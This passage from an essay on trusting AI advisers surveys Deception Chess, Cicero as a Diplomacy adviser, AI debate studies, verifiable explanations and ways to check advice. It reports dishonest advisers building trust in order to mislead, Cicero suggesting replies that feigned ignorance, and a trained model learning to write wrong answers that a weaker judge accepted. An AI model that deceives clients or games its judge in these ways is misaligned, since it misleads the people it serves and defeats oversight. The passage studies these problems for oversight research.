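Advisers may also want their client to fail. In 2023 some members of the discussion site LessWrong tested this situation with chess, as a rough model of people asking AI systems they don't trust how to make AI safe. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A weak player, who would probably have lost without help, played against a computer with advice from three stronger players. Two of the three advisers were secretly trying to make the player lose.

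The player, Alex, won, partly because the computer made several mistakes, including giving away a pawn. The dishonest advisers recommended good moves for much of the game to gain trust, and one of them talked Alex out of a poor queen move that the honest adviser had supported. Later the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice to reach a simple winning endgame, and Alex refused because a sacrifice looked suspicious. At the end, Alex put the probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser at 70 per cent.

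Max, who played the second game and lost, was new to chess and sometimes got confused by the notation. On move 22, a dishonest adviser suggested taking a rook, and the honest one insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, so Max took the rook immediately and lost his queen. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who suggested the move was lying, though he may not have been sure when he made it.

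Alex won while trusting a liar, and Max lost despite identifying one, so spotting the honest adviser apparently did not decide these games. The gap in skill may have mattered more. Max could not follow the advisers' analysis for more than a move or two, so they argued about general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves.

Zane organised only two games, which is weak evidence for any conclusion, because one win in two fits almost any true success rate. The player's job is also easier than a strategist's in one respect, because the effects of bad advice in chess often show within a few moves.

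### Advice from a stronger Diplomacy player

The board game Diplomacy is closer to strategic advising than chess is. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. A player wins by controlling more than half of the territories called supply centres. Meta's AI system Cicero plays the game and negotiates in ordinary language. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

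Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. They ran 12 games with 41 human players, some of whom had never played before. Every turn, they randomly assigned each player to get no advice, suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, or both. Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves and veterans 6.4 per cent. Both groups accepted a smaller share of the suggested messages.

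Players did best on turns when they received both kinds of advice. Suggested moves alone seemed to help slightly, while suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The effects were small, and 12 games are too few to measure them well. Having no advice, for example, lowered a player's result by about 0.05 of a supply centre per turn. Novices did seem to benefit, finishing with more supply centres than they started with in four of the five games in which they received both kinds of advice.

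Cicero also played in these games, which gives a rough baseline for the AI alone. It won eight of the 12 games while filling roughly half of the seats. The result shows no sign of synergy, but it could be due to luck, and the human players received no advice on some turns and ignored most of the advice they did get.

Some of the people who ignored the advice had good reasons. One player, as Italy, had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Cicero suggested replies that feigned ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support, and kept the city. Players also found the advice short-sighted in complicated positions because it neglected their allies. It can be easier to check whether advice fits a plan than whether it is good. For example, a player who was planning an alliance with a neighbour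 might receive a strong set of moves that attacked that neighbour. The player could not verify that the moves were strong, but could see that they would wreck the alliance.

### Judging an argument between two AIs

A person who can't check one adviser might learn more by listening to two who disagree. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

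Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a text the judges had not fully read. The arguments did not help (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The same group also tried adding a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

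Later researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer and is therefore wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing two people debate and 74 per cent after hearing one person. When AIs argued instead, debate gave no advantage. The AIs quoted less than half as much evidence as the people did and often repeated themselves.

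*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges could answer questions about a science-fiction story that only their AI advisers could read. Software marked which of the advisers' quotations really came from the story. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time unaided, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with two debaters. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

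People usually come to strategic questions with opinions, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent. A single adviser left average accuracy about the same, but many judges changed their minds, both for better and for worse. The adviser changed the minds of 75 per cent of judges when they were wrong and it argued for the right answer, and 51 per cent when they were right and it argued for the wrong one. The judges' stated confidence, treated as a forecast, had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The second score is worse than they would have got by giving every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true.

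In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, organisms that scientists might one day build from mirror-image molecules. They balanced their groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

| Experiment with human judges | One adviser | Two debaters |
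|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people arguing | 74 | 84 |
| The same, AIs arguing | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | 78 | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | From 61 to 60 | From 63 to 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | From 51 to 49 | From 41 to 58 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last two rows give accuracy before and after the advice. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and finished not far above it. The final 9-point gap between the two groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

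Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. In the same study, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree. The critic improved the judging in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

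In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a client could easily apply the idea by asking a critic for something testable instead of an opinion.

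An adviser that learns from its clients' approval may get better at persuading them without getting better at advising. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic also argued before the judge, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. But this worked only when the length of critiques was limited. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more and more.

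Nearly all the human judges in these experiments chose between two answers, one of which was right. When a board hears a debate between two plans, both could be bad, even if the debate is excellent.

### Open disagreement and confidence

James Evans, the sociologist who wants AI products to show users the AI's internal disagreements, describes his own experiments in *Can AI Do Strategy?*. People who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. When the researchers gave the AI an obvious bias for or against the person's first opinion, people did much better but felt less confident. In another version, two AIs argued in front of the person, one on either side of the person's bias. People again did better, and they also felt that their confidence better matched what they knew.

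Evans's essay gives no figures for these effects. If they are large, the drop in confidence under the second version is mostly good, because people who were confident and wrong ought to become less sure. That version may still be hard to sell. Ming's participants disliked the model that asked them questions, and executives may likewise prefer an adviser who makes them feel certain.

### Explanations that people can verify

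Clients often ask an adviser to explain a recommendation. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. The paper reviews 29 comparisons from earlier experiments in which an AI gave both advice and an explanation. In the five where the explanation made the answer easy to verify, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well without the explanation.

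The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did. A fairer test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiments.

Their main example is a maze through which an AI has drawn a path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the AI's path is wrong, though another may exist. Most explanations in the experiments instead listed the factors that had influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. Such a list can be accurate without showing whether the defendant will reoffend. The AI may also be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, which makes people trust it more.

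If people can verify answers, even a poor adviser is useful. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right and h the share the person gets right alone. A person who recognises every right answer from the AI, and works out the rest alone, will be right on

a + (1 − a) × h

of the questions, if the AI's successes have nothing to do with how hard the person finds a question. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time raises a person from 50 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. That is synergy with an adviser far weaker than the person. A computer-checked proof takes the same principle to an extreme, because nobody has to understand 17 million lines to accept the theorem. The BCG consultants who argued with GPT-4 got plenty of further justification but little that would have exposed a wrong recommendation.

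Strategic recommendations resemble a harder version of the maze, one with three exits. The AI names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. The person can see that the path works, but not that the other two exits are farther away. Fok and Weld expect this explanation to help little unless the AI draws the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a detailed case for entering Brazil does not show that Brazil is a better choice than India or Mexico. The AI could make an equally detailed case for each country, but the client still couldn't verify most of the claims, because they would be about the future.

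Partial verification can still help. Fok and Weld think people would benefit from seeing 90 per cent of a path. An AI that advises against a takeover could cite a contract clause as one of its reasons. A lawyer could read the clause in a few minutes and learn whether that reason was real, though not whether the takeover was a bad idea.

### Substitutes for checking the advice itself

When clients can't verify advice, they can rely on the adviser's track record, ask a second system, check a sample of the work, or try the advice on a small scale. All of these work less well when outcomes come late or when different advisers make the same mistakes.

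| Substitute | What it needs | When advisers share errors | When outcomes come late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Many results on similar questions | All the records look good until the shared error matters | Too few results to compare advisers |
| Independent second system | Different sources of error | Agreement means little | Still possible, but nobody learns how independent the systems are |
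| Spot checks | A reliable way to settle each sampled item | Works only if the checker doesn't share the error | Covers facts and calculations, not forecasts |
| Reversible trial | A small scale, a quick measure and a way back | The trial may test the wrong option or measure the wrong thing | The trial ends before the important results arrive |

A track record takes longer to build than most clients would guess. If one adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, the gap between them will be only about twice its standard error after each has answered 150 questions. A forecasting service can collect 150 results in a few months, but a board that makes four major decisions every ten years would need 375 years.

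Even an adviser's long track record is of limited use. Fok and Weld point out that someone who always defers to the adviser with the better record can never do better than that adviser. To do better, they have to know when the adviser tends to fail, as photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow. The trained manager in the chess simulations needed thousands of finished games to learn something like this about its two partners. A dishonest adviser can also deliberately build a good record, as the liars in Deception Chess tried to do. Comparing advisers' records will not reveal a mistake they all make, such as forecasters' habit of underestimating progress in AI.

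The value of a second system depends on how independent its mistakes are. Take two systems that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94 per cent

of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the figure is still 80 per cent. A client who sees only that they agree can't tell which situation this is.

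Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, some of which were told to start from a false belief. Seven copies of the same model were, if anything, slightly less accurate after discussing a question, falling from 51 to 48 per cent. Seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent, but they also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not fully explain the improvement. In panels of three copies, outnumbered judges gave in 26 per cent of the time when they were right and 18 per cent of the time when they were wrong. Panels of seven were not clearly better than panels of three.

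The human groups in the study did best when the researchers counted their votes and gave more weight to confident judges. That raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, and discussing the debate with each other added nothing. A client with several advisers should probably collect their answers separately before letting them talk.

Spot checks are useful for estimating how often an adviser is wrong, but they are likely to miss any particular mistake. If 2 per cent of an AI's thousand findings are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one wrong finding. If only one finding is wrong and the plan depends on it, the same sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it. Checking the findings that would change the decision is better, but the recipient has to know which ones those are, and a dishonest adviser would put its lies where it expected nobody to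 check.

The people checking can be unreliable too. *Bias in the Loop* warns that reviewing an AI's suggestions can trigger biases that make the reviewers perform worse. In its experiment, 2,784 people were given tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked whether an AI had copied the values correctly, which is far easier to check than a market analysis.

A client can test advice without understanding it by running a reversible trial and seeing what happens. The trial also gives a new estimate of the benefit of an option that may have looked best partly by luck. But small benefits take a large trial to detect. If sales normally vary by 10 per cent from shop to shop, a retailer would need about 200 shops following the AI's plan and 200 carrying on as before for a 2 per cent gain to be twice its standard error. Trials can also mislead when they leave out something that matters at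 full scale. For example, a rival may ignore a new product in one town but cut its prices when the product goes on sale nationwide.

Late results are a harder problem. The Kenyan trial, for example, may have ended before some owners' advertising paid off. The official who licenses chip exports could approve one small shipment as a trial, but that would only show whether the paperwork works, not whether full-scale exports would shorten the American lead.
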